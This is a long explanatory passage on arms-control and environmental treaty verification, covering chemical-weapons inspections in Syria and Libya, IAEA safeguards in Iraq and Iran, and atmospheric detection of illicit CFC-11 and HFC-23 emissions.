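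Israeli air strikes have also hindered the inspectors. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in December 2024, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Syria's ambassador to the UN, Ibrahim Olabi, told the Council in September 2026 that repeated Israeli attacks had forced visits to be cancelled and had at times stopped the work completely. Turkey's delegate warned that such strikes can release toxic chemicals and destroy evidence. Israel's fear was reasonable in the week that Assad's army dissolved, but after a strike on a suspected store, inspectors have no count of what was in it. UNSCOM had the same problem in the Iraqi desert, although the Iraqis who blew up their missiles at least knew how many there had been.

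Money seems to be less of a problem than it was. Somalia's delegate, speaking for three African members of the Council, put the OPCW's needs at 9.1 million for 2026 and 11.3 million for 2027, without naming a currency (the OPCW budgets in euros). At the same meeting, the American delegate said that a trust fund for the Syrian missions now covered the expected costs for both years.

That money pays for the inspectors, but Syria also needs protective equipment, vehicles, secure storage and trained people, because the convention makes the state responsible for finding, declaring and destroying its weapons. An OPCW assessment from November 2025 lists these needs, and one of its aims is to train staff not to break the chain of custody, as somebody did with the 75 cylinders. Britain told the Council that it had committed nearly $9.5 million to destruction work led by Syria, about twice what it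 had given to the OPCW's fund. Syria coordinates such help through a group of states called the Breath of Freedom Task Force. Russia objects that the group has no mandate from the OPCW.

Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that in November 2026 Syria asked for a joint roadmap and timetable for finishing the inspections and the destruction, so that the exceptional measures against it could end. The request is fair, because the present government is answering for weapons it did not make. A timetable can set dates for visiting sites, translating documents and destroying what is already in the stores at al-Qutayfah and Homs, but not for finding a store that no one in the present government has heard of.

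## Searching for sites that nobody declared

The inspectors who questioned Syria usually started from a discrepancy in its declaration. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret plant, its declaration may show no discrepancy, because all the declared material is still accounted for. Inspectors then have to find the plant itself, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

### Iraq's calutrons

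In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel in a few declared buildings and correctly found that none was missing. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a bomb, but the war interrupted the work and inspectors later accounted for the material. Meanwhile, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at Tarmiya, a large plant north of Baghdad, Iraqi engineers were enriching uranium that the IAEA did not know about.

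Iraq's undeclared enrichment program used calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a slightly tighter curve than the rest, so they land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then given them up as too expensive, so few analysts expected anyone to use them again.

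Some of the uranium came from Al Qaim, a fertiliser plant that also made yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. American aircraft bombed it on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. Kelley writes that the United States knew what the plant produced but the IAEA did not. The standard safeguards agreement would not have revealed it, because full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Iraq could therefore supply its secret machines without drawing on the stock that inspectors were counting.

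After the war, resolution 687 let inspectors go beyond the declared buildings. At Tarmiya in May 1991, they saw large halls with a very large electricity supply and got no convincing explanation for them. Swipe samples contained uranium that had been enriched or depleted, which Iraq's declared work could not account for. In June, an Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces described the calutrons, and satellite images showed crews moving large metal discs from their magnets.

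Guards kept inspectors out of the barracks that held the discs until the discs were gone. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at a military site near Fallujah and photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been working on three methods of enrichment. By then the calutrons had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium.

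The inspectors needed the engineer to explain what the discs in the images were, and the images made his story easier to believe. The inspectors also needed the right to drive to Fallujah that day.

### What each tool can find

Satellites can photograph a site without the state's consent, but analysts often cannot tell from the images what an activity is for. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that images from February 2026 showed regular work at enrichment sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. Inspectors did not know what the workers were doing because Iran had shut them out. An army shed holding a few hundred shells might look like any other shed from above.

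To take an environmental swipe, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles. Uranium dust clings to floors and air ducts for years. In 2003 Iran refused to let inspectors sample the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, until it had refitted the building, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium. A particle does not show who made it, however. Iran said that most of its highly enriched dust had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA compared the dust with swipes from parts in Pakistan, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

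Swipes are also of little use for tracing material after it has been moved. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes samples that inspectors took in 2019 and 2020 at Iranian sites linked to past nuclear activity. The inspectors concluded that the sites had held material and equipment, including small uranium cylinders that may have been full, and that these items might have been moved to an unknown place in late 2003 or early 2004. As of May 2025, Iran still had no technically credible explanation for undeclared material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). This is good evidence that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but it does not help find the cylinders.

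Short-notice access works well against anything large, because nobody can clear a production hall in two hours. It works less well against small items such as hard disks, which one person can carry away. In PNNL's conversations, Perricos calls access "the most important thing". Iraq had to accept it anywhere and at any time, with no say over the inspectors' nationality, their equipment or the length of their stay. Even there, according to Kelley, teams almost always agreed some times and places with the Iraqis for practical reasons. Rare exceptions included surprise seizures of documents and raids on trading houses.

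Inspectors could trace Iraq's centrifuge programme through procurement records because it relied on German specialists and on special steel and carbon-fibre parts from abroad. Iraq's calutrons were harder to trace this way because Iraqi factories made much of the equipment and the imports looked ordinary.

Inspectors try to interview staff separately and ask about details that a rehearsed story would not cover, such as who repaired the pumps. Informants who have left the country are freer to talk, but some lie. An Iraqi refugee code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account in its case for war in 2003, and he later admitted that he had made it up.

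Money may encourage such inventions. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". IAEA director general Rafael Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

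Governments that share intelligence may still withhold a correct lead, as the United States evidently did with Al Qaim.

### From a tip to an inspection

When a tip names a site, analysts compare the tip with the declaration, older images, trade records and earlier samples. They try to find out where the tip came from, since two governments that report the same thing may both have heard it from one defector. Before visiting the site, inspectors should work out what they would expect to find if the tip were true. A hidden enrichment plant, for example, would need electricity and ventilation and would leave uranium dust. If inspectors find none of these, the tip is less likely to be true.

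Inspectors can dismiss some tips without visiting a site. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Its staff had compared the letterheads, signatures and official titles with genuine ones, and one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years before its date. Other tips require a visit. Hans Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, later said that intelligence tips had led his teams to something in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The inspectors were using the tips properly, and the tips' failures should have lowered confidence that there was a hidden arsenal.

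Even a true tip is of little use without an exact location. In one story from PNNL's conversations, South Africa's own air force flew to the country's nuclear test site in the Kalahari with the wrong coordinates and circled repeatedly, looking for it.

A team with wide powers can arrive unannounced, watch the exits and take samples before anyone cleans up, but an agency with weaker powers has to ask for access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes one such request. On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and asked to check the stock. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had been illegally attacked, and it did not let the inspectors in.

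To avoid such confrontations, the IAEA often proposes what Kelley calls a "transparency visit", an informal trip that both sides can describe as voluntary. The visit lets a government clear up an embarrassing question in private, but the government can decline it without formally breaking its agreement.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional addition to states' safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more than nuclear material, including every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines and concentration plants, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge rotors or calutrons. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment.

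Under these rules Iraq would have had to declare Al Qaim, the other buildings at Tuwaitha and the calutron workshops. It would presumably have lied about them, but that would have required more lies, which inspectors could have checked against imagery, trade data and one another.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site to check that it contains nothing undeclared, and to many other declared locations to resolve a question or inconsistency. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but it can be two hours or less for a place on a site where they are already working. They can take environmental samples and look at records.

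The IAEA's right of access is narrower at a location that the state has not declared. The agency may name a place where it wants to take environmental samples, but a state that says it cannot provide access only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means. States can also shield commercial and military secrets during a visit. Before sampling air or water across a wide area, the agency must get its Board to approve the method and then consult the state.

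The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so states with something to hide can stay out. Iran never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA says it cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" in Iran until Iran applies the protocol again.

### The challenge inspection

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Any member can demand an inspection of any location in another member's territory, declared or not, if it suspects a breach. The other state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

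The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 36 hours to take the team to the edge of the site. The two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see, and the state may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to particular rooms. The team may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before it goes inside. With the minimum notice, this gives the state five days, enough time to drive away a few truckloads of shells. But monitoring of vehicles at the exits starts earlier, and residues are harder to remove than shells.

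No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although the OPCW regularly practises for one. A government that requests one has to accuse another publicly and say enough about its suspicions to expose its sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will claim to have been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. Members can also ask each other for clarification, privately or through the Executive Council, and some have preferred to do so. In Syria, the Council's special decision of 2013 allowed inspections of suspected sites without the challenge procedure.

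The political consequences of demanding a challenge inspection probably matter more than the five days. The IAEA has also almost never used its special inspection, and Kelley thinks that demanding one could set off a major crisis. Invoking a right to inspect becomes a more serious accusation the longer that right goes unused. The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, as its supporters argue, but it did not stop Libya from leaving filled weapons out of its declaration.

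### Libya's filled shells

Libya joined the convention in early 2004, weeks after Muammar Gaddafi announced that he was giving up his banned weapons. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a larger quantity of precursor chemicals, a former production plant, and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs while OPCW inspectors watched.

Late in 2011, after Gaddafi's government fell, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW that they had found undeclared chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells, were filled with mustard agent. They were at Ruwagha, a desert depot where Libya also kept its declared mustard agent. The old government had declared the agent and the empty bombs but not these ready-to-use weapons. The new government finished destroying them in early 2014 with American and German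 help.

American and British experts had toured Libyan weapons sites from late 2003, and OPCW inspectors had measured the declared stock, sealed it and returned to watch its destruction. But the OPCW inspectors worked from Libya's list. They could confirm that the declared mustard was there, but the shells held agent that Libya had not declared. Syria's declaration had an obvious gap because it listed too few munitions for its chemicals. Libya's thousands of bombs could have held all its declared mustard, so inspectors had less reason to question its figures.

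To find the shells, someone would have had to ask about a particular depot or persuade a soldier to talk. No member demanded a challenge inspection, and there was little reason to expect one. Gaddafi had handed over his nuclear equipment and seemed to gain more from honesty than from a few hundred old shells. Officers who knew about the shells had good reason to keep quiet while he was in power. The account became more complete after the government changed, as later happened in Syria.

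The cache was small by military standards, but fighters in the 2011 war could have seized usable chemical weapons that no inspector knew existed.

### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran presents another difficulty because inspectors lost track of enriched uranium they had counted shortly before. Until June 2025 the IAEA kept continuous track of the stock through seals, cameras and frequent visits. Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, puts the inspection effort at more than 1,000 person-days a year.

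Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the dates when inspectors had last been to each place:

| Place | Last inspection |
|---|---|
| Uranium conversion plant, Isfahan | 21 May 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Enrichment plant, Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
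| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| Workshops for centrifuge parts | February 2021 |
| New enrichment plant, Isfahan | never |

On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began and they never went. Although Iran declared the plant, inspectors still do not know where it is. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reports that diplomats think it is in the tunnels near the city.

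The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60. At 60 per cent, the 440.9 kg contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. Those 8 kg contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, or under a fifth of a significant quantity, so 440.9 kg is a good starting figure.

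The agency knows far less about what has happened since. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025). By then Iran had let inspectors back into some undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and from then until the autumn inspectors got into only the Bushehr power station.

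In November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency could not conclude that there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material", according to The Business Times. This means the agency could not rule out diversion, though it did not accuse Iran of it. In March he had said he believed a significant amount of the most enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In June he described a "widespread impression" that the stock had not moved, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

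Given these statements, a large reconstruction effort at the known sites is unlikely, but they provide little information about the uranium. Rauf estimates that all the uranium enriched to 60 per cent could fit into 16 or more cylinders about a metre long and 12 centimetres across. A truck could carry them, and a satellite image of the truck leaving a tunnel would not show its load.

Iran says it cannot readmit inspectors while the American president threatens to bomb its facilities again. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA's Board had referred the case to the Security Council in September. Iran's worry has some basis, since military attacks followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and an accurate list of the uranium's locations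 would help an attacker choose targets. The agency has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, but it insists that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement. The agency cannot confirm that the uranium is still there without a list and a visit.

To restore the account, the IAEA needs Iran to submit a special report on the bombed facilities and the material they held, together with updated design information. Inspectors then have to verify this information on site. Rauf notes that the agency has records from May and June 2025 with an accurate count of the tagged cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment. With these records, inspectors could look for each tag, weigh the cylinder and measure what is inside.

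The explosions may have burst some cylinders and scattered their contents among concrete, unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. If the 60 per cent material was in 16 equal cylinders, each held about 27.6 kg of uranium, including up to 16.5 kg of uranium-235. If two could not be recovered, more than a significant quantity would be unaccounted for, even if Iran had taken nothing. Inspectors would have to use residues and damaged parts to estimate how much had spilled, much as UNSCOM did with Iraq's missiles, and a large error could hide a diversion.

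Even if inspectors found every cylinder, they could not rule out a secret plant. Iran removed the IAEA's additional monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and how much uranium ore concentrate it had produced. The IAEA says it cannot recover this knowledge. Iran could therefore have machines and raw uranium that the agency has no record of, as Iraq did before 1991.

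## Measuring banned gases in the air: CFC-11 and HFC-23

A centrifuge in a closed hall leaves almost nothing outside for inspectors to measure, but the gases controlled by the Montreal Protocol are much harder to hide. The protocol's members have agreed to stop or cut their production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they report their figures each year to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The treaty gives nobody a general right to inspect factories, but scientists can measure the gases in the air and calculate how much of each the world is releasing (a "top-down" estimate). Twice since 2018, such estimates have been well above what countries' reports could explain.

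### What makes a gas measurable

CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon that manufacturers used mainly to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Countries agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. Four of its properties let scientists check whether production has stopped without entering a country.

Nearly all CFC-11 eventually escapes into the air, though foam can hold it for decades. It spreads through its hemisphere within a couple of months and across the equator in about a year, so a few stations on remote coasts and mountains are enough to measure the global average. Rain does not wash it out, and it hardly reacts with anything until it reaches the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart. This takes about 52 years on average. CFC-11 also has no significant natural source. Methane comes from wetlands and cattle as well as industry, so extra methane in the air would not show that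 anyone had broken a rule.

### The balance for CFC-11

The calculation resembles a material balance, except that the countries being checked do not supply the figures:

emissions = change in the atmospheric burden + burden ÷ lifetime

The burden is the total mass of the gas in the atmosphere. Dividing it by the lifetime gives the amount that sunlight destroys in a year. If the burden stays constant, emissions must equal that loss, and if it falls, they must equal the loss minus the fall.

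Scientists measure CFC-11 in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of its molecules per trillion molecules of air. One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes. In the mid-2010s the concentration was about 230 ppt, or 5.6 million tonnes. This total is a slight overestimate because the concentration is lower in the stratosphere than near the ground. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so the atmosphere was losing about 107,500 tonnes of it a year.

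In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They estimated that emissions had averaged about 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and had then risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The effect of that rise on a burden of 230 ppt is as follows:

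| | Without the rise | With the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes a year) | 54,000 | 67,000 |
| Destroyed (tonnes a year) | 107,500 | 107,500 |
| Change in burden (tonnes a year) | −53,500 | −40,500 |
| Change in concentration (ppt a year) | −2.2 | −1.7 |

The extra 13,000 tonnes slowed the decline by about half a ppt a year. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the concentration, so the stations needed very precise instruments and several years of readings to detect it.

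The lifetime is the least certain figure. If it were 57 years, the atmosphere would lose only about 98,000 tonnes a year, and emissions calculated from the same measured decline would be about 9,500 tonnes lower. But the estimates for the years before and after 2012 would fall by nearly the same amount, so the size of the rise is more reliable than the totals.

### A rise that nobody had reported

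Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam was still leaking, but those emissions should have declined slowly as the foam ran out of gas. But the concentration in the air fell by about 2 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast.

New emissions accounted for about half of this slowdown. Another part was expected, because the atmosphere loses less CFC-11 each year as the amount it holds falls. Winds might also have carried less CFC-11 up to the part of the stratosphere where sunlight destroys it, which would slow the decline near the ground even without new emissions. In 2016 Montzka was still presenting the slowdown at conferences as a puzzle that either new emissions or a change in the stratosphere might explain.

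Two further observations pointed to emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent. Most industry is in the north, so new emissions raise the concentration there first. Slower removal of CFC-11 in the stratosphere would be unlikely to widen the difference so much. High readings of CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which sometimes receives air from eastern Asia, also began to coincide with high readings of other industrial chemicals.

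Montzka's team ran three-dimensional models of the atmosphere to see how much of the slowdown winds could explain. The results confirmed that emissions had risen but suggested that the rise might be as little as half the 13,000 tonnes. This was strong evidence that somebody was releasing more CFC-11, though the amount was less certain. The finding also did not identify the country responsible, because the gas is thoroughly mixed by the time it reaches the remote stations.

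### Tracing a plume

To locate the source, scientists needed stations downwind of it that took frequent readings. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used two such stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma on a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. The stations measure the background level when the wind comes from the open Pacific, and their readings can rise above it for hours when the wind brings polluted air from the continent.

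A computer model of the weather then follows the air backwards from the station for several days and records where it passed close to the ground. For each area of land, the model gives a sensitivity, which is how much the station's reading would rise if that area emitted a given amount. The measured excess over the background is the sum of all the contributions:

excess = (sensitivity to A × emissions from A) + (sensitivity to B × emissions from B) + …

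In an invented example, the air reaching the station on Monday has crossed only region A. The sensitivity is 2 ppt for every thousand tonnes emitted a year, and the station records an excess of 6 ppt, so A must emit 3,000 tonnes a year. On Thursday the air has crossed both A and B, the sensitivity to each is 1 ppt per thousand tonnes a year, and the excess is 7 ppt. Region A accounts for 3 ppt of this, so B must emit 4,000 tonnes a year.

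Real calculations use thousands of readings and many small areas, and neither the weather model nor the instruments are perfect. Many different maps of emissions would fit the readings about equally well. Researchers therefore start with a rough guess, such as emissions spread evenly over the land, and adjust it to fit the readings. The result may then reflect the guess more than the measurements. To check for this in the East Asian work, researchers ran four versions of the calculation, based on two different weather models. In a later analysis, they also compared a starting guess of evenly spread emissions with one that followed population, and ran the calculation with each station alone. The results agreed well enough to rule out the starting guess as their only source.

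Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Readings from elsewhere showed no significant increase, but few other industrial regions had a suitable station. The rest of the global rise could have come from parts of China that the stations on the two islands hardly detect, or from another continent.

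### Old foam or new production

A government accused on this evidence could reply that the gas came from foam made legally decades earlier. Demolition crews release CFC-11 when they break up old refrigerators and insulated buildings, and the treaty does not forbid these releases.

The timing and place of the rise make old foam unlikely as the main source. Old foam leaks slowly, and demolition would have had to increase abruptly after 2012 to add thousands of tonnes a year. Much of the old foam was in Europe and North America, which had used the most CFC-11, and stations there detected no comparable increase.

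Other gases provide a better test of whether CFC-11 was being newly made. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the same process usually yields some CFC-12, a related refrigerant. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and breaking up old foam would not release extra carbon tetrachloride. Emissions of these two gases then declined one to two years before those of CFC-11. New production would lead to this order, because leaks from the factory stop when production does, while foam made with the CFC-11 keeps releasing it.

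In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In June, eleven months before Rigby and colleagues published their map, *New York Times* reporters had heard similar accounts in Shandong. Neither the companies' statements nor the map would have been conclusive alone, because salespeople may exaggerate and the modelled location of a plume may be wrong. But the investigators and the scientists used entirely different evidence and identified the same region and industry.

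China ordered inspections of foam makers and chemical suppliers across the country, closed illegal producers and promised to monitor carbon tetrachloride more closely. The quantities that officials reported seizing were far too small to account for the emissions. Measurements of the air were a better guide to the result. In 2021 scientists reported that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, 10,000 tonnes less than the yearly average for 2014–2017 and less than before the rise. Global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

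China's campaign probably contributed to the decline but may not have started it. Judging by the carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, production had begun falling in 2017 or 2018, and the first public report of the rise appeared only in May 2018.

### HFC-23 and the Kigali Amendment

The second discrepancy, which concerns HFC-23, is still unresolved. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also the raw material for non-stick plastics. If a factory does nothing to prevent it, HFC-23 forms in amounts equal to 1 to 4 per cent of the HCFC-22. HFC-23 does not harm the ozone layer, but it is a greenhouse gas 14,800 times as strong as carbon dioxide over a century, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on treaty negotiations.

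In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended it to such gases. Since 2020, or since they ratified the amendment if that was later, countries have had to destroy HFC-23 from these factories "to the extent practicable". By the end of 2023 every country that reported making HCFC-22 had accepted this duty.

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give the measurements needed for the balance. The average concentration in 2023 was 36.8 ppt, an increase of 0.97 ppt on the year before. One ppt of HFC-23, a lighter gas than CFC-11, weighs about 12,400 tonnes, and IISD gives its lifetime as 222 years. So:

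emissions = (0.97 × 12,400) + (36.8 × 12,400 ÷ 222) ≈ 12,000 + 2,100 = 14,100 tonnes

Using a more detailed model of the atmosphere, the panel's scientists estimated HFC-23 emissions at 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700. An earlier paper, *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), estimated 14,000 tonnes, give or take 900, which is five times what countries had reported for 2021. The HFC-23 estimate depends much less on the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere than the CFC-11 estimate does, because most of it comes from the measured growth in concentration. A satellite instrument that measures the gas at altitude recorded nearly the same growth as the ground stations, 1.03 ppt a year compared with 1.07.

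The factories' declared emissions are far smaller by comparison. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), written by the treaty's industrial experts, gives totals of 959 tonnes for 2023 and 1,003 tonnes for 2024. China reported more than 90% of the emissions in both years. India reported zero emissions from five plants for 2023, as it had for the two previous years.

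Those totals do not cover every source. Some HFC-23 also escapes when companies make plastics from HCFC-22, or when they use HFC-23 itself in electronics, fire protection and very cold refrigeration. The panel estimates that all such sources emit 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year. With these included, the panel can explain 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes a year, but about 14,000 tonnes entered the air each year from 2022 to 2024. It cannot explain the difference of around 10,000 tonnes, which has the same warming effect over a century as nearly 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

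Scientists also considered whether HFC-23 might form in the air from other fluorinated chemicals, which would mean that not all of it comes from industry. Two laboratory studies in 2025 found that when sunlight breaks down the key intermediate, only about 0.17 per cent of it turns into HFC-23. Montzka and colleagues therefore halved their upper limit for this source, to about 215 tonnes a year.

### Where the missing gas might come from

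Regional estimates explain less than half of the total. Montzka and colleagues give these for 2023, again relying on Gosan for eastern Asia:

| Region | Inferred from the air (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | under 1, for all of Japan |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (2022) |
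| Australia | 25 | 55 |
| All measured regions | 6,100 ± 700 | |
| World | 14,200 ± 700 | |

The reported figures are only roughly comparable, because the Asian figures cover factories making controlled substances, while the European and Australian figures cover all uses. But differences in definitions can't explain why the figure for eastern China is more than six times what the whole country reported.

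The measured regions account for 43 per cent of the world's emissions, leaving about 8,100 tonnes, give or take 1,000, from elsewhere. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States, which have no estimate since 2019, generated only about 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that countries reported generating in 2023, or some 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had destroyed none of it, and the other known sources had added their maximum of 2,500 tonnes, nearly 4,000 tonnes would remain unexplained. That gas must have come from parts of China, Japan or Europe that the stations do not cover well, from factories whose output nobody reported, or from a process that nobody has identified.

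The history of the gap between measured and expected HFC-23 emissions suggests that inaccurate reports of destruction explain part of it. From 1995 to 2014 the two figures differed by an average of only 700 tonnes. For several of those years, factories in China and elsewhere earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 under a UN scheme that required verification. Since 2012 the expected figure has relied on what countries report. Between 2014 and 2019 the reported destruction in a few developing countries rose by more than 15,000 tonnes a year, and the gap grew from almost nothing to about 15,000 tonnes. If factories had destroyed that much more gas, emissions should have fallen sharply, but they rose. Stations also recorded a rise in eastern China.

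An unidentified source would have to have started in 2015, just as reports of destruction increased, and industrial experts have looked for one without success. Overstated destruction is therefore more likely to be the main cause. Factories reported generating 24,376 tonnes in 2023 and emitting 959, so by their own figures they kept 96 per cent out of the air. If the whole gap came from these factories, they kept out only about half.

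Nobody has proved this, however. Factories still destroyed about half of the gas, so the reports cannot be wholly false. The gap has also narrowed since 2019, even though HCFC-22 production grew by 15 per cent, which suggests that some factories have improved. An estimate for eastern China cannot show which factories released the gas, or whether a destruction unit was broken, switched off or never installed.

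The industrial experts express doubt in the same terms as weapons inspectors, writing that, given the size of the difference, "a question arises about the completeness of the data". They also find large, unexplained variations between countries in emissions per factory, and too little information on how countries calculate their figures to be confident that all use the same method.

### What the parties have decided

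Governments have responded mildly. In November 2025 they asked the two expert panels for another update. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2* invites countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain their methods "on a voluntary basis", to report how much HFC-23 they generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025, and to examine their own emissions "as appropriate". The decision names no country and requires no inspection. China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information, and 14 parties sent data.

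HFC-23 was on the agenda again when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes renewed concern about the discrepancy and calls for better estimates, reporting and monitoring.

CFC-11 was easier to act on than HFC-23. Any new production of CFC-11 for foam was illegal, so China could look for unlicensed makers and shut them down. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, but HCFC-22 factories are legal, and the rule requires them to destroy the by-product only as far as practicable. Showing that a factory is breaking that rule would require its production logs, the running hours of its destruction unit and measurements at its vents, none of which can be obtained from a monitoring station on an island 500 kilometres away.

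### What the stations miss

Detecting a violation through air measurements can take years. CFC-11 emissions began rising in about 2013, but scientists didn't announce the rise until 2018, which gave whoever made the gas several years to sell it. Scientists located the main source in 2019 and reported in 2021 that emissions had fallen again. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because winds alone can change the measurements from one year to the next.

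More stations would help to locate sources faster. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) meeting of the parties reports that advisers have identified ten regions and locations that would fill gaps in the network. They are still evaluating the suitability of five of these, including the available infrastructure. Even a good station detects only the emissions that prevailing winds carry to it. Gosan is well placed to monitor eastern China, but nobody knows what fraction of the country's HFC-23 emissions contributes to its readings.

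The Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay for developing countries to comply with the treaty, has opened a funding window for monitoring. Stations will have to compete with other work for that money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that before the Kigali meeting, the industrial experts estimated the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier contributions, according to a later allAfrica article. The previous three-year total was $965 million. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat warned in July 2026 that at current rates of spending and payment its own cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 and it would be unable to operate.

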